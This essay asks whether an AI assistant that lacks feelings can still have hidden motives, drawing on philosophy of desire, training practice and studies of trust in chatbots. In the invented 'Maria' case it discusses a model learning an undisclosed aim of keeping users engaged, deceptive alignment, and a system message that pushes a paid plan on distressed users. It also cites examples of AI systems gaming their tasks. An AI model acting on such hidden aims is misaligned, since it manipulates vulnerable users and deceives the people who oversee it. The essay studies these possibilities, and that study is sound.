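# Does an AI system without feelings have no hidden motives?

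## What does it mean to say that a machine has no feelings and so no hidden motives?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. People use them to write code and letters, and many also confide in them about loneliness, grief or trouble at work. The replies often sound kind. Whether any feeling or motive lies behind the kindness is partly a question for philosophers of mind, who study what it takes to feel or want something. It is also a question for AI safety, which studies how AI systems come to act against people's interests and how to prevent it.

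Some people reason that a machine feels nothing, so it wants nothing and cannot have hidden motives. Others take the sympathy in an assistant's replies as a sign of good faith. Both groups are quick to trust the machine, though they hold opposite ideas of what it is.

### From no feelings to no motives

In *Robot says*, an essay based on her June 2018 lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Margaret Boden argued that nothing matters to an AI system. She compared AI systems with the hero of a Henry James novella, a dutiful man to whom nobody has ever really mattered. According to her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), when people asked whether robots would take over, she answered that they "certainly won't want to", because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling".

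Boden had robots seizing power in mind. For an assistant in a chat window, the same reasoning runs:

1. A system has a hidden motive only if it wants something that it does not disclose.
2. A system wants something only if it can feel.
3. An AI assistant feels nothing.
4. So an AI assistant has no hidden motive.

The argument is logically valid, meaning that anyone who accepts its three premises must accept its conclusion, so any fault must be in a premise.

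Developers disagree about premise 3. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, asserts it without qualification. He says in eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Chief Rejects Robot Consciousness Hype* that people feel terrible when they are in pain, whereas an AI system only produces the appearance of such an experience. Anthropic is less sure. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's document on Claude's intended character leaves open whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Even if Suleyman is right, the conclusion still depends on the other two premises.

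The philosopher John Searle defends something close to premise 2. In a 2014 book review, he argued that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must suppose its malice to be real, and that without consciousness "there is no possibility of its being real". Consciousness is broader than feeling, since a being might see colours and hear sounds without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. But Searle and Boden reach the same conclusion about a machine with no experience at all, and philosophers who hold other theories of desire reject that conclusion.

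Searle's critics mostly did not dispute his claim about consciousness, but they denied that it was reassuring. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. One of his examples is a machine that gets its actions approved by changing the people who approve them. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2018) made a similar objection to Boden. It argued that, without caring about anything, learning systems already find cheats that nobody foresaw when setting the task, and a self-driving car might avoid collisions by forcing other cars off the road. The communication scholar Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), granted that computers have no psychological life but worried that people already treat them as if they had one.

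Searle has a point about malice, since a machine without experience can't bear a grudge. But people who ask an assistant for advice are more likely to worry that the advice serves somebody or something else. Whether premise 1 holds then depends on what "hidden motive" means. If it means a wish that someone feels and conceals, the argument may well be sound, but the user learns very little from it. If it means an undisclosed purpose behind the behaviour, the premise is false. A slot machine wants nothing, but it is designed to make money for its owner, so its lack of wants is no reassurance to a gambler.

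### From sympathy to good faith

The other inference starts from the assistant's tone. A user describes a bad week, and the assistant replies that it is so sorry to hear it. In premise form:

1. The assistant expresses sympathy for me.
2. Whoever expresses sympathy for me cares about me.
3. Whoever cares about me acts in good faith toward me.
4. So the assistant acts in good faith toward me.

Among people, premises 2 and 3 have many exceptions but are still decent rules of thumb. People also have a reason to look for care before they trust someone. The philosopher Annette Baier, whom *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes, distinguished trusting people, which means relying on their good will, from merely relying on their dependable habits. A user who wants to trust an assistant in Baier's sense therefore needs some sign of good will, and in a chat window the wording of the replies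 is nearly the only evidence available.

Interviews and online posts contain traces of both inferences. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with nineteen people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most had found the chatbots kind, non-judgmental and "expecting nothing in return". That last phrase contains a little of each inference, since it suggests both warmth and an absence of wants. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines posts from eleven Reddit communities. One poster, reluctant to burden friends, trusted AI more than some of those friends. A user quoted in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) felt deserving of care after talking to a chatbot and trusted it more than human support.

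These groups are small or self-selected, so they cannot show how common such reasoning is. People who value the comfort also do not always trust the advice that comes with it. One person Siddals and colleagues interviewed felt safer with a chatbot than with friends or therapists, but did not really trust its advice.

### Why the two inferences clash

If the assistant feels nothing, the words "I'm so sorry" may still be apt and may help, but they are not evidence of sorrow. A participant in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) said that a chatbot's apparent sadness was not genuine because somebody had programmed it to be sad.

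Developers can choose whether a chatbot that expresses sympathy also says it has no feelings, which makes the clash between the two visible. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of how chatbots appeal to adolescents, used two invented conversations with a student whose group ignores their ideas. One chatbot replies that this sounds really frustrating. The other calls it challenging, adds that AI has no feelings, and still offers support. Both chatbots express sympathy, but only the second tells the student not to read a feeling into it.

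Someone could try to keep both inferences by saying that care needs no feeling. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient and still look after the patient well, and perhaps an assistant cares in that sense. This is a reasonable view of care, but if a system can care without feeling, it becomes hard to defend premise 2 of the reassuring argument, that a system cannot want anything without feeling. Someone could instead say that the assistant really does feel sympathy, but that means giving up premise 3.

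A system could feel nothing and still pursue a goal it hasn't disclosed. People who relied on either its lack of feelings or its kind words would then wrongly conclude that it had no hidden motives.

### Feelings, aims and motives

Much of the confusion comes from using the same word for different things. Here, a feeling is a state that is pleasant or unpleasant for the one who has it, such as toothache, stage fright or fondness for a dog. A functional emotion is an internal state that influences behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not it is felt. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes such states in one version of Claude. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with the word "loving" appeared before and during the comforting reply. The researchers add that their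 results do not show whether the model feels anything.

An aim is an outcome that a system adjusts its behaviour to bring about when circumstances change. Readers of Conscious Entities argued over whether a robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger on a low battery has a desire, or whether it wants electricity only in the sense that a falling rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill. By this definition, the vacuum cleaner has a simple aim whether or not it has a desire, because it will go around a chair to reach its charger, whereas a wall just stops the rock.

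A hidden motive is an undisclosed aim behind an assistant's behaviour that would change a user's trust if the user knew of it. A financial adviser who earns an undisclosed commission on the pension she recommends has a hidden motive, even if she is truly fond of her client. Her fondness is no evidence against it. A client who concludes from her warmth that she is honest makes a sincerity inference, which means forming a belief about someone's motives from how they sound or what they supposedly feel. Both arguments above are sincerity inferences about machines, one from an absence of feeling and the other from a show of it.

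### How companies make an assistant

An assistant's sympathetic manner has a history, as the adviser's fondness did, and it begins with prediction. A language model, the program at the core of an assistant, consists of billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers have it guess what comes next in a vast collection of text and adjust the numbers whenever it guesses badly. OpenAI's example, quoted in Fortune (2023), was a sentence that said someone didn't turn left and stopped before the word for the direction they did turn. The model learns grammar, facts and biases from billions of sentences. It also learns how people write when they are upset and how others console them, because, as Anthropic notes, angry and contented customers write different messages.

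A model at this stage continues text and has no settled manner. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example replies to imitate, then have it produce its own replies, score them, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores may come from human reviewers who follow written guidelines, or from other models. Companies also write down the character they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and plays a crucial role in training. When presenting the document, Anthropic described a Claude that can speak frankly and "from a place of genuine care".

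At least one developer, then, deliberately aims for a caring tone. That doesn't show the care is fake, since the same document might succeed in producing an assistant that reliably serves its users. But training that rewards the tone can produce it whether or not that effort succeeds, so the tone is only weak evidence that the assistant reliably serves its users.

Finally, the company puts the model into a product. It can place a system message, which the user normally does not see, before the conversation to tell the model what to do and how to sound. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's public rules for model behaviour, points out that memory, monitoring and other product features also shape what users encounter. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two companies' apps.

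### Three places where a hidden motive can lie

In an invented case, Maria has lost her job and writes to an assistant late in the evening. It tells her that it is sorry and that she deserved better. When she says she should go to bed, it asks how her family took the news, and she stays. An hour later it recommends a paid plan, which would let it remember her situation and help with job applications.

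Nothing in this conversation is clear evidence of a hidden motive. A good friend might also ask about her family, and the paid plan might be worth the money. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveys people on how often an AI encouraged them to keep talking with it, but counting such moments doesn't show what caused them. In Maria's case, a hidden motive could lie in the model, the training process or the company.

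If the hidden motive lies in the model, the model has learned an aim, such as keeping users in conversation. It would then adapt its replies to whatever threatens that aim. It would suggest a shorter chat when Maria is tired, and find a reason to talk the call through first when she thinks of ringing her sister. This could happen without anyone planning it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. A model might even behave well in training because doing so protects a different aim, a possibility that researchers call deceptive alignment.

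A motive in the training process doesn't require the model to have an aim. For example, a developer might score replies partly by whether users came back the next day, without telling them. If warm replies that ended in a question scored well, training would make them more frequent. The model that talks to Maria would then ask its question out of habit, even on an evening when another question was sure to drive her away. "Motive" is a slightly strained word for this, since perhaps nobody wanted to keep Maria up late. Still, the question results from a measure she has never heard of, and she would trust the question less if she had. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its published rules, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

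In the simplest case, the hidden motive belongs to the company. Someone there wants subscriptions and writes into the system message that the assistant should mention the paid plan once a distressed user has talked for an hour, and the assistant complies. The assistant's lack of feelings does not rule out this motive, because it belongs to people, who do feel and want things. OpenAI has published a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. It also promises never to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through system messages in its own products. Maria cannot check these promises about the company's intentions from inside the conversation.

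The three can influence one another. A company that wants subscriptions may choose return visits as its measure, and training on that measure may leave the model with an aim of its own. But they have to be investigated differently. Someone with access can read the system message, and the developer can disclose what it rewarded. A learned aim isn't written down anywhere, so finding it means testing how the model behaves when circumstances change, or examining its internal workings.

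Suppose Maria tells the assistant that it seems very keen on the paid plan, and it answers that it is only a program, has no feelings and wants nothing from her. All of that could be true, and the system message would still contain the line about the paid plan.

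## What do people infer about an AI's motives from its lack of feelings or its expressed sympathy?

Maria might find that answer reassuring or a little too convenient. Researchers have mostly studied related questions, including how people decide whether something has a mind, and how they blame algorithms, deal with AI sales agents, take advice from chatbots and confide in them. Most people in these studies see little or no feeling in a machine, but they draw quite different conclusions about its motives.

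### How people judge other minds

Much of this research goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). Mind perception is the everyday judgement of what, if anything, goes on inside another being. In the study, 2,399 people compared pairs of characters online, on one of 18 mental capacities at a time, as Science News reported in *Two dimensions of mind perception*. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) lists the 13 characters, including a five-month-old infant, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot.

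The answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain, pride and joy, while agency covers self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. A character can rank high on one and low on the other, so someone can think a robot is clever without thinking it feels anything.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think it is too early to conclude that people see mental life as having just these two parts. The two dimensions may only capture how people see the differences between kinds of beings. This objection matters less for chatbots, because most users are thinking about how a chatbot differs from a human, and a later study found a similar split in judgements of ChatGPT. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language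 models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on twenty mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for states such as memory, planning and reasoning, and 12 for states such as happiness, fear and resentment.

In the 2007 survey, desire falls under experience, along with hunger and pain, while planning falls under agency. People who doubt that a chatbot feels anything may therefore doubt that it desires anything, even if they think it plans well. That intuition is roughly premise 2 of the reassuring argument.

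### Bad offers and biased algorithms

Sales offer a way to test the reassuring inference, because customers usually assume that a seller wants something from them. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared how consumers respond to offers from AI and human agents. People were more likely to accept a worse-than-expected offer, and were more satisfied with it, when it came from an AI, but they responded more positively to a better-than-expected offer when it came from a human. The paper attributes both results to perceived intentions. People see a human who asks for more than they expected as selfish and one who asks for less as kind, but they perceive weaker selfish or kind intentions in an AI agent.

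The customers are right that software quoting a price does not keep the money. But if a traveller expects to pay £80 for a ticket and a chatbot asks for £100, the extra £20 still goes to somebody. The customers judged the agent they were dealing with, and because it seemed unselfish, they were readier to accept a poor deal. Garvey and colleagues discuss the ethical problem of companies using AI to overcome people's resistance to bad offers.

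They also found that people see stronger intentions in an AI agent when it has humanlike features. A company would then have a reason to present a plain machine when its offer is poor and something more like a person when its offer is generous. Either way, the customer could learn little about the company from the agent's appearance.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, studied a more serious wrong, sex discrimination in hiring. In the basic version of their experiments, participants read about AeonTech, an invented company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit traced the problem to the first round of screening, which gave each applicant one to five stars. Some participants read that a human specialist had systematically given women fewer stars than men, while others read that a self-learning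 algorithm had. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs.

In the first study, with 230 people after exclusions, the average rating for this prejudiced motivation was 54 for the algorithm and 72 for the human. The second study, with 770 people, also measured outrage at the discrimination, which averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. The difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much prejudice each participant perceived. People were also less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination than by the human's in five more studies covering race, age and gender, one of them with about 1,500 people in Britain.

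People gave machines less credit as well as less blame. When screening produced unusually high gender equality, participants rated a company lower if an algorithm had done the screening (42 out of 100) than if a person had (51). This matches what Garvey and colleagues found about generous offers.

Still, a prejudice rating of 54 is well above zero. As Bigman and colleagues point out, their participants treated algorithms as capable of prejudice but saw less of it in them. The gap was not simply due to ignorance, since among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, it was larger for those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI.

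For someone worried about hidden motives, it matters whether the company escapes blame along with the machine. The results on this are mixed. 

In one study, before participants heard of any discrimination, their outrage at a company called AeonTech was 24 out of 100 when it used an algorithm for screening and 11 when it used a human. After they heard of the discrimination, their outrage was about equal either way, so the algorithm's apparent lack of malice did not protect the company. But in another study, participants who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly. In the eighth study, people were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

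Participants could also consider the machine's makers if they knew something about them. In a study of 783 people, the researchers varied the description of the firm that had programmed the algorithm. In one version, the firm was run by men, had a reputation as a hostile workplace for women, and systematically paid men more. In another, it was run by women, paid men and women equally, and had equal numbers of male and female programmers.

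| Who rated the applicants | Prejudice seen (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist firm | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, with no information about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Participants judged the algorithm to be about as prejudiced as the human when its programmers were sexist. Bigman and colleagues note that participants' dislike of the sexist firm may have affected all their answers. Even so, the result suggests that people see less motive in a machine partly because they know nothing about who made it. People chatting with an assistant likewise rarely know what its developer rewarded in training.

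To avoid bringing in the programmers, the researchers also varied how humanlike the algorithm sounded. Some participants read that it formed tastes and preferences like a person on a hiring committee, and others read that it was a tool for computing information. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at about 52. This suggests that people who see more of a motive in a machine are not always angrier at what it does.

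*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found contrary evidence. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both this project and the earlier one, and the team acknowledged the contrast with earlier work, but their conference abstract doesn't explain it. The larger set of studies deserves more weight because it includes many replications. Still, given the contrary result, it isn't settled that people see machines as motiveless.

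Even the larger set doesn't isolate the effect of feelings. The researchers averaged disliking women, which is a feeling, and not wanting to hire them, which could be just an aim, into one score. The studies therefore show that people often see less ill will in an algorithm, but not whether this is because they think it feels nothing.

### Feelings, intelligence and advice

Colombatto and colleagues measured feelings separately and compared the ratings with behaviour. Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier. It was right about 62 percent of the time, roughly as often as the participants themselves. When it contradicted them, they switched 58 percent of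 the time.

People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who saw more capacity for experience in it took its advice less often, though this second relationship was weaker. People were also asked separately whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and those who thought it more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The data were about fifty times more probable if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated than if they rose together.

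People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT also reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It seems that some people say they trust an apparently conscious assistant but still keep their own answer, which is one reason to measure trust by more than a questionnaire.

People who saw less feeling in ChatGPT took more of its advice, but this is weak evidence that people infer a lack of hidden motives from a lack of feelings. The study measured existing beliefs and did not change them, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern. For example, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika tended to see more consciousness in ChatGPT and to take less of its advice. Most participants also saw hardly any feeling in ChatGPT, so the comparison is largely between people who saw none and people who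 saw a little.

More importantly, nobody in this experiment had to think about motives. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an AI with emotions may seem volatile, biased or unpredictable. Of these, only bias has much to do with a system's motives, and ChatGPT has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about the population of Colombia. The researchers add that emotions may matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. Maria's conversation is closer to that kind of advice than to geography questions.

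People can also come to trust an AI because of its intelligence, without attributing feelings to it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 people. In the main studies, participants read about either an invented system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as very low or extremely high, while others read that a breakthrough had suddenly raised it.

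These ratings didn't show whether people expected a more intelligent agent only to understand moral norms better or also to care more about following them, so in later studies Myers and Everett asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately. They defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working toward. By this definition, a more intelligent system might well know more about moral norms, but its goals need not be good. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to be more concerned with avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In a study of 362 people, a sudden rise in intelligence had about twice as large an effect on these expectations for OmegaAI as for Tom.

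This can be reconciled with the finding that AI sales agents seem to lack benevolence as well as selfishness, because participants also rated Tom's moral motivation higher than OmegaAI's overall. People may expect little good will from a machine at first, but more when they hear that it is clever. In one of the pilot studies, people who read optimistic forecasts of AI's intelligence expected future AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

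Myers and Everett accept that more capable models now tend to match human moral judgements better, but they credit this largely to developers' deliberate safety work. Someone who trusts an assistant because it is capable may therefore be right for the wrong reason, since they would also trust an equally capable model whose developer had skipped that work.

### When a chatbot sounds kind

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports the most direct experiment on beliefs about a chatbot's motives. People read a short statement about a mental health chatbot's inner motives, then talked with it. MIT News describes the experiment in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* The 310 participants talked with the chatbot for about half an hour. One group read that it cared about their well-being, another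 that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

Of the people who read that the chatbot was caring, 88 percent believed the description, compared with 79 percent of those who read that it had no motives and 44 percent of those who read that it was manipulative. MIT News suggests that people may try to see the good in AI as they do in one another. The difference may also reflect a flaw in the experiment, because the warning about manipulation was false. Someone who talked to the chatbot for half an hour and found no malice in it had a fair reason to reject the warning.

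People who thought the chatbot was caring also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. In the sympathy argument, kind words are evidence of a good motive. Here the influence was at least partly in the other direction, because giving people a belief about the motive beforehand made an identical chatbot seem kinder. The conversation could then strengthen that belief, since people who expected care wrote more positive messages and the chatbot answered in a more positive tone. If Maria had read in an advertisement that her assistant cared about her, some of the warmth in its replies might have been a response to the warmth in her own messages.

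In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines that predict words, as useful tools, or as companions able to connect with their users. Another group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities, including having intentions and feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else.

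In a follow-up with 604 people, the videos made little difference to how much participants relied on a model's answers to factual questions, except that those who had watched the machine video relied less on the model when its answers were inconsistent. One might have expected the opposite if thinking of AI as a mere mechanism generally put people at ease. But the questions were again factual, and people can doubt a model's competence because its answers are inconsistent without suspecting it of any motive.

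Neither experiment varied how sympathetic the chatbot sounded, but Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their study covered more than 2,000 interactions but had only 115 participants, most of them young adults. They instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to vary its warmth and competence with 58 participants, and its cognitive empathy (recognising what another person feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) with the other 57. It varied these at three levels, from minimal to maximal. The conversations were about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

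Competence had the largest effect on trust. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 points for the same change in warmth. Cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. So a reply showing that the assistant understood why Maria was upset might raise her trust somewhat, but adding that it felt her pain might not raise it further.

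Longer contact does not seem to have much effect on this. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared five days of friendly conversation with an AI chatbot to journaling. People rated the technology's empathy at 68 after the conversations and 52 after journaling, but their trust in AI chatbots was practically the same after both.

These results count against a simple version of the sympathy argument, in which every kind word increases trust. But trust ratings combine confidence in someone's ability with confidence in their intentions. A participant who rated a warm chatbot half a point higher may have thought it well-meaning, or may just have found it more pleasant.

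*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people who had all experienced a chatbot as empathetic. Almost all regarded this empathy as a programmed imitation. Most thought a chatbot could not share their emotions or care about them, yet they valued being understood and getting useful help. Almost all said they disclosed more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, in some cases about grief or trauma.

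People can know that the sympathy is simulated and still lower their guard. For some, the lack of feeling was part of the attraction. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because it had no genuine empathy and he would not feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. This is similar to inferring that an AI without feelings has no hidden motives, but more modest. He may well be right that a program won't think less of him, but that doesn't mean nobody else will read or use what he types.

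A few participants did go further and expected the makers of an empathetic chatbot to protect their data better. One said that if a chatbot existed to offer empathy, he would assume its creators had made users' security a priority, whereas he suspected that ChatGPT would use his conversations for training. He was inferring a company's sincerity from the manner of its product. Another participant was warier and pointed out that users don't really know who is behind a chatbot.

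Sympathy could also arouse suspicion. A few participants felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to the user's frustration instead of the failure. One said it "glosses over errors" and just reacts to the irritation. These users also inferred a motive from expressed sympathy, but a bad one, because the kind words came without help.

Other people object to sympathy from a machine whether or not it helps them. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* reports on a chatbot designed to help people see stressful events in a different light. One participant found it annoying just because it was a chatbot, and another disliked its "mimicking empathy". A third called its message kind despite knowing that it was automated. The first two comments suggest that an AI label can make comforting words less valuable to some people. The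 study can't measure how much less, because no participant read the same words attributed to a human.

One participant in the same study drew the opposite conclusion, saying that they did not trust software that cannot feel emotions. Bigman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people similarly opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions in medicine, law and war, partly because machines have no emotions. A lack of feeling can suggest that a machine has no malice, or that nothing would hold it back.

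### How common are the two inferences?

It is easier to measure how many people believe an AI lacks feelings than how many draw conclusions about its motives from that belief. When Colombatto and colleagues asked participants about ChatGPT's consciousness in mid-2024, 43 percent chose the lowest possible rating. The rest allowed at least some possibility that it was conscious, but the median rating was only 6 out of 100. In a survey a year earlier, 33 percent had chosen the lowest rating. The researchers attribute the increase to differences between the samples, so it doesn't prove that scepticism is growing.

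The belief that machines bear less ill will than people also seems fairly common, though the four contrary studies are a reason for caution. This belief is weaker than the belief that an assistant has no hidden motive, because someone can think an algorithm is less prejudiced than a recruiter and still suspect the company that bought it. The 79 percent who accepted that a chatbot had no motives had just read the researchers' statement that it had none, so their answers don't show how many people would assume it unprompted.

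The weaker effects of expressed sympathy are again easier to find than the full inference. Warmth raises trust a little, and nearly everyone Cao and colleagues interviewed shared more with a chatbot that seemed empathetic, but only a few expected better treatment from its makers. The researchers used "a few" to mean less than a quarter of their 21 participants, and they deliberately recruited users who had perceived empathy in a chatbot, so the result can't be used to estimate how common this expectation is among the public.

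None of these studies fully tests either inference. To test what people infer from a lack of feelings, researchers would have to vary whether people believe an assistant has feelings, keep its apparent intelligence the same, and ask whether it might be serving an undisclosed purpose. To test what people infer from expressed sympathy, they would have to give the same advice in warmer and cooler words and ask the same question. Kadambi and colleagues varied the warmth but asked about trust instead of motives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did ask about motives, but they varied how the assistant was introduced. Researchers would also have to ask about the assistant and the company separately in both tests, because a user like Maria could think well of one and badly of the other.

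## Can a system have aims without feeling anything?

Many people who see no feeling in a chatbot see no desire in it either. In the 2007 survey of mind perception, desire belonged to the same dimension as hunger and pain. Philosophers have several accounts of what wanting is, and only some of them support premise 2 of the reassuring argument, that a system wants something only if it can feel.

### What is a desire?

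The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She typically makes herself a cup, or at least feels an urge to. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, she keeps thinking about tea, and having some seems like a good idea to her. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects make her state a desire and which only tend to accompany it. The choice of theory rarely matters for people, because the effects usually occur together, but a machine might have some without the others.

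The most widely held theory defines desire by action. Michael Smith, who defended it in 1987, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Pleasant thoughts about the thing desired are then a side effect. The reference to belief excludes tics, since otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The theory still has trouble with a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and who serves that way because the belief unnerves him. He would count as wanting to double fault. Some philosophers therefore say that a desire must have the function of producing the action, which a belief about double faults does not have.

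Neither version mentions feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that such an account defines desire by how desire works with belief to produce action. A machine without feelings could therefore have desires, provided it has something that works like belief.

Critics object that some desires lead to no action at all. For example, someone can wish never to have been born but can't act on that wish. This may be a good reason to include feelings in a general theory of desire, but it gives little support to premise 2, because a hidden motive is a cause of behaviour. Maria has no reason to worry about a wish that never affects the assistant's replies.

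The theory that does support premise 2 defines desire in terms of pleasure instead of action. It holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be so and displeased when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson, one of its defenders, argues that desire requires consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also thinks there could be creatures that have no disposition to act but find some things pleasant and others unpleasant. He says these creatures would seem to want the things that please them.

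If he is right about them, a being can want things without being disposed to act. It doesn't follow that a being can't want things without feeling, which is what premise 2 needs. Also, people are usually pleased because they have got what they wanted, so the wanting seems to come before the pleasure and to be different from it.

Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004 that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from rewards. He based this theory on the brain system that releases dopamine, whose output he takes to be a learning signal. Carolyn Morillo had earlier identified dopamine release with pleasure and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, but Schroeder replies that pleasure is only one of the system's effects. Rats that have lost the system can apparently still enjoy tastes. On Schroeder's theory, a creature that by its nature can neither move nor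 feel could have desires, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy admits is likely to seem outlandish.

Schroeder's theory seems to fit language models only in part. Developers train them with rewards, but the scores usually come from outside the model. Developers also normally stop adjusting a model before the public uses it, so Maria's assistant is no longer learning from rewards when she writes to it. The theory may therefore give a better case for desires in a model during training than in the finished assistant.

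Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* that Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer can work out the physics, assume that the thing will do what its designer intended, or take the "intentional stance". Taking this stance means treating the thing as having beliefs and desires and asking what would be rational for it to do. If the stance yields predictions that nobody could feasibly get otherwise, then on Dennett's view the thing really does have those beliefs and desires.

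A chess player can't predict a computer's next move by tracing the current through its circuits, but asking whether it wants to capture her bishop can help. Dennett also warned against attributing more than the predictions require. A thermostat may count as wanting to keep something at a certain level, but not as having beliefs about rooms and boilers. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that theories of this type allow for desires in very simple creatures, and differ sharply from views that desire requires consciousness or sentience.

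A system could want things without feeling anything if Smith, Schroeder or Dennett is right about desire. That doesn't refute premise 2, because the pleasure theory might be true. But anyone who uses the premise to reassure the public is relying on a disputed theory.

### The best case for the premise

One argument for the pleasure theory uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is just disposed to turn on radios. He doesn't do it to hear news or music, or because he enjoys it. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers discusses Declan Smithies's view that Radioman has no good reason to turn on radios and doesn't really want to. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question, whatever the user has said, might be rather like him.

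Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios, though his reason isn't especially good. It may not matter who is right for anyone worried about hidden motives, because they would want to know about Radioman's disposition whether or not it counts as a desire.

Evidence from brain damage gives the premise more support. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient called Elliot, who had lost frontal lobe tissue to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he showed little emotion, even about his own misfortunes. He could list many sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation, then remark that he still wouldn't know what to do. At work, he might spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. He lost his job and his savings, and his marriage ended. Damasio concluded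 that emotions help people decide by marking some options as good or bad before they have reasoned everything through.

*Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post that cites Peter Carruthers's book *Human Motives* (2024), also gives feeling the main role in human decisions. It argues that an urge to act matters only indirectly, because suppressing it can take effort and so be unpleasant. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Kant similarly says of beings with great knowledge but no capacity for pleasure or displeasure that "everything would be the same to them".

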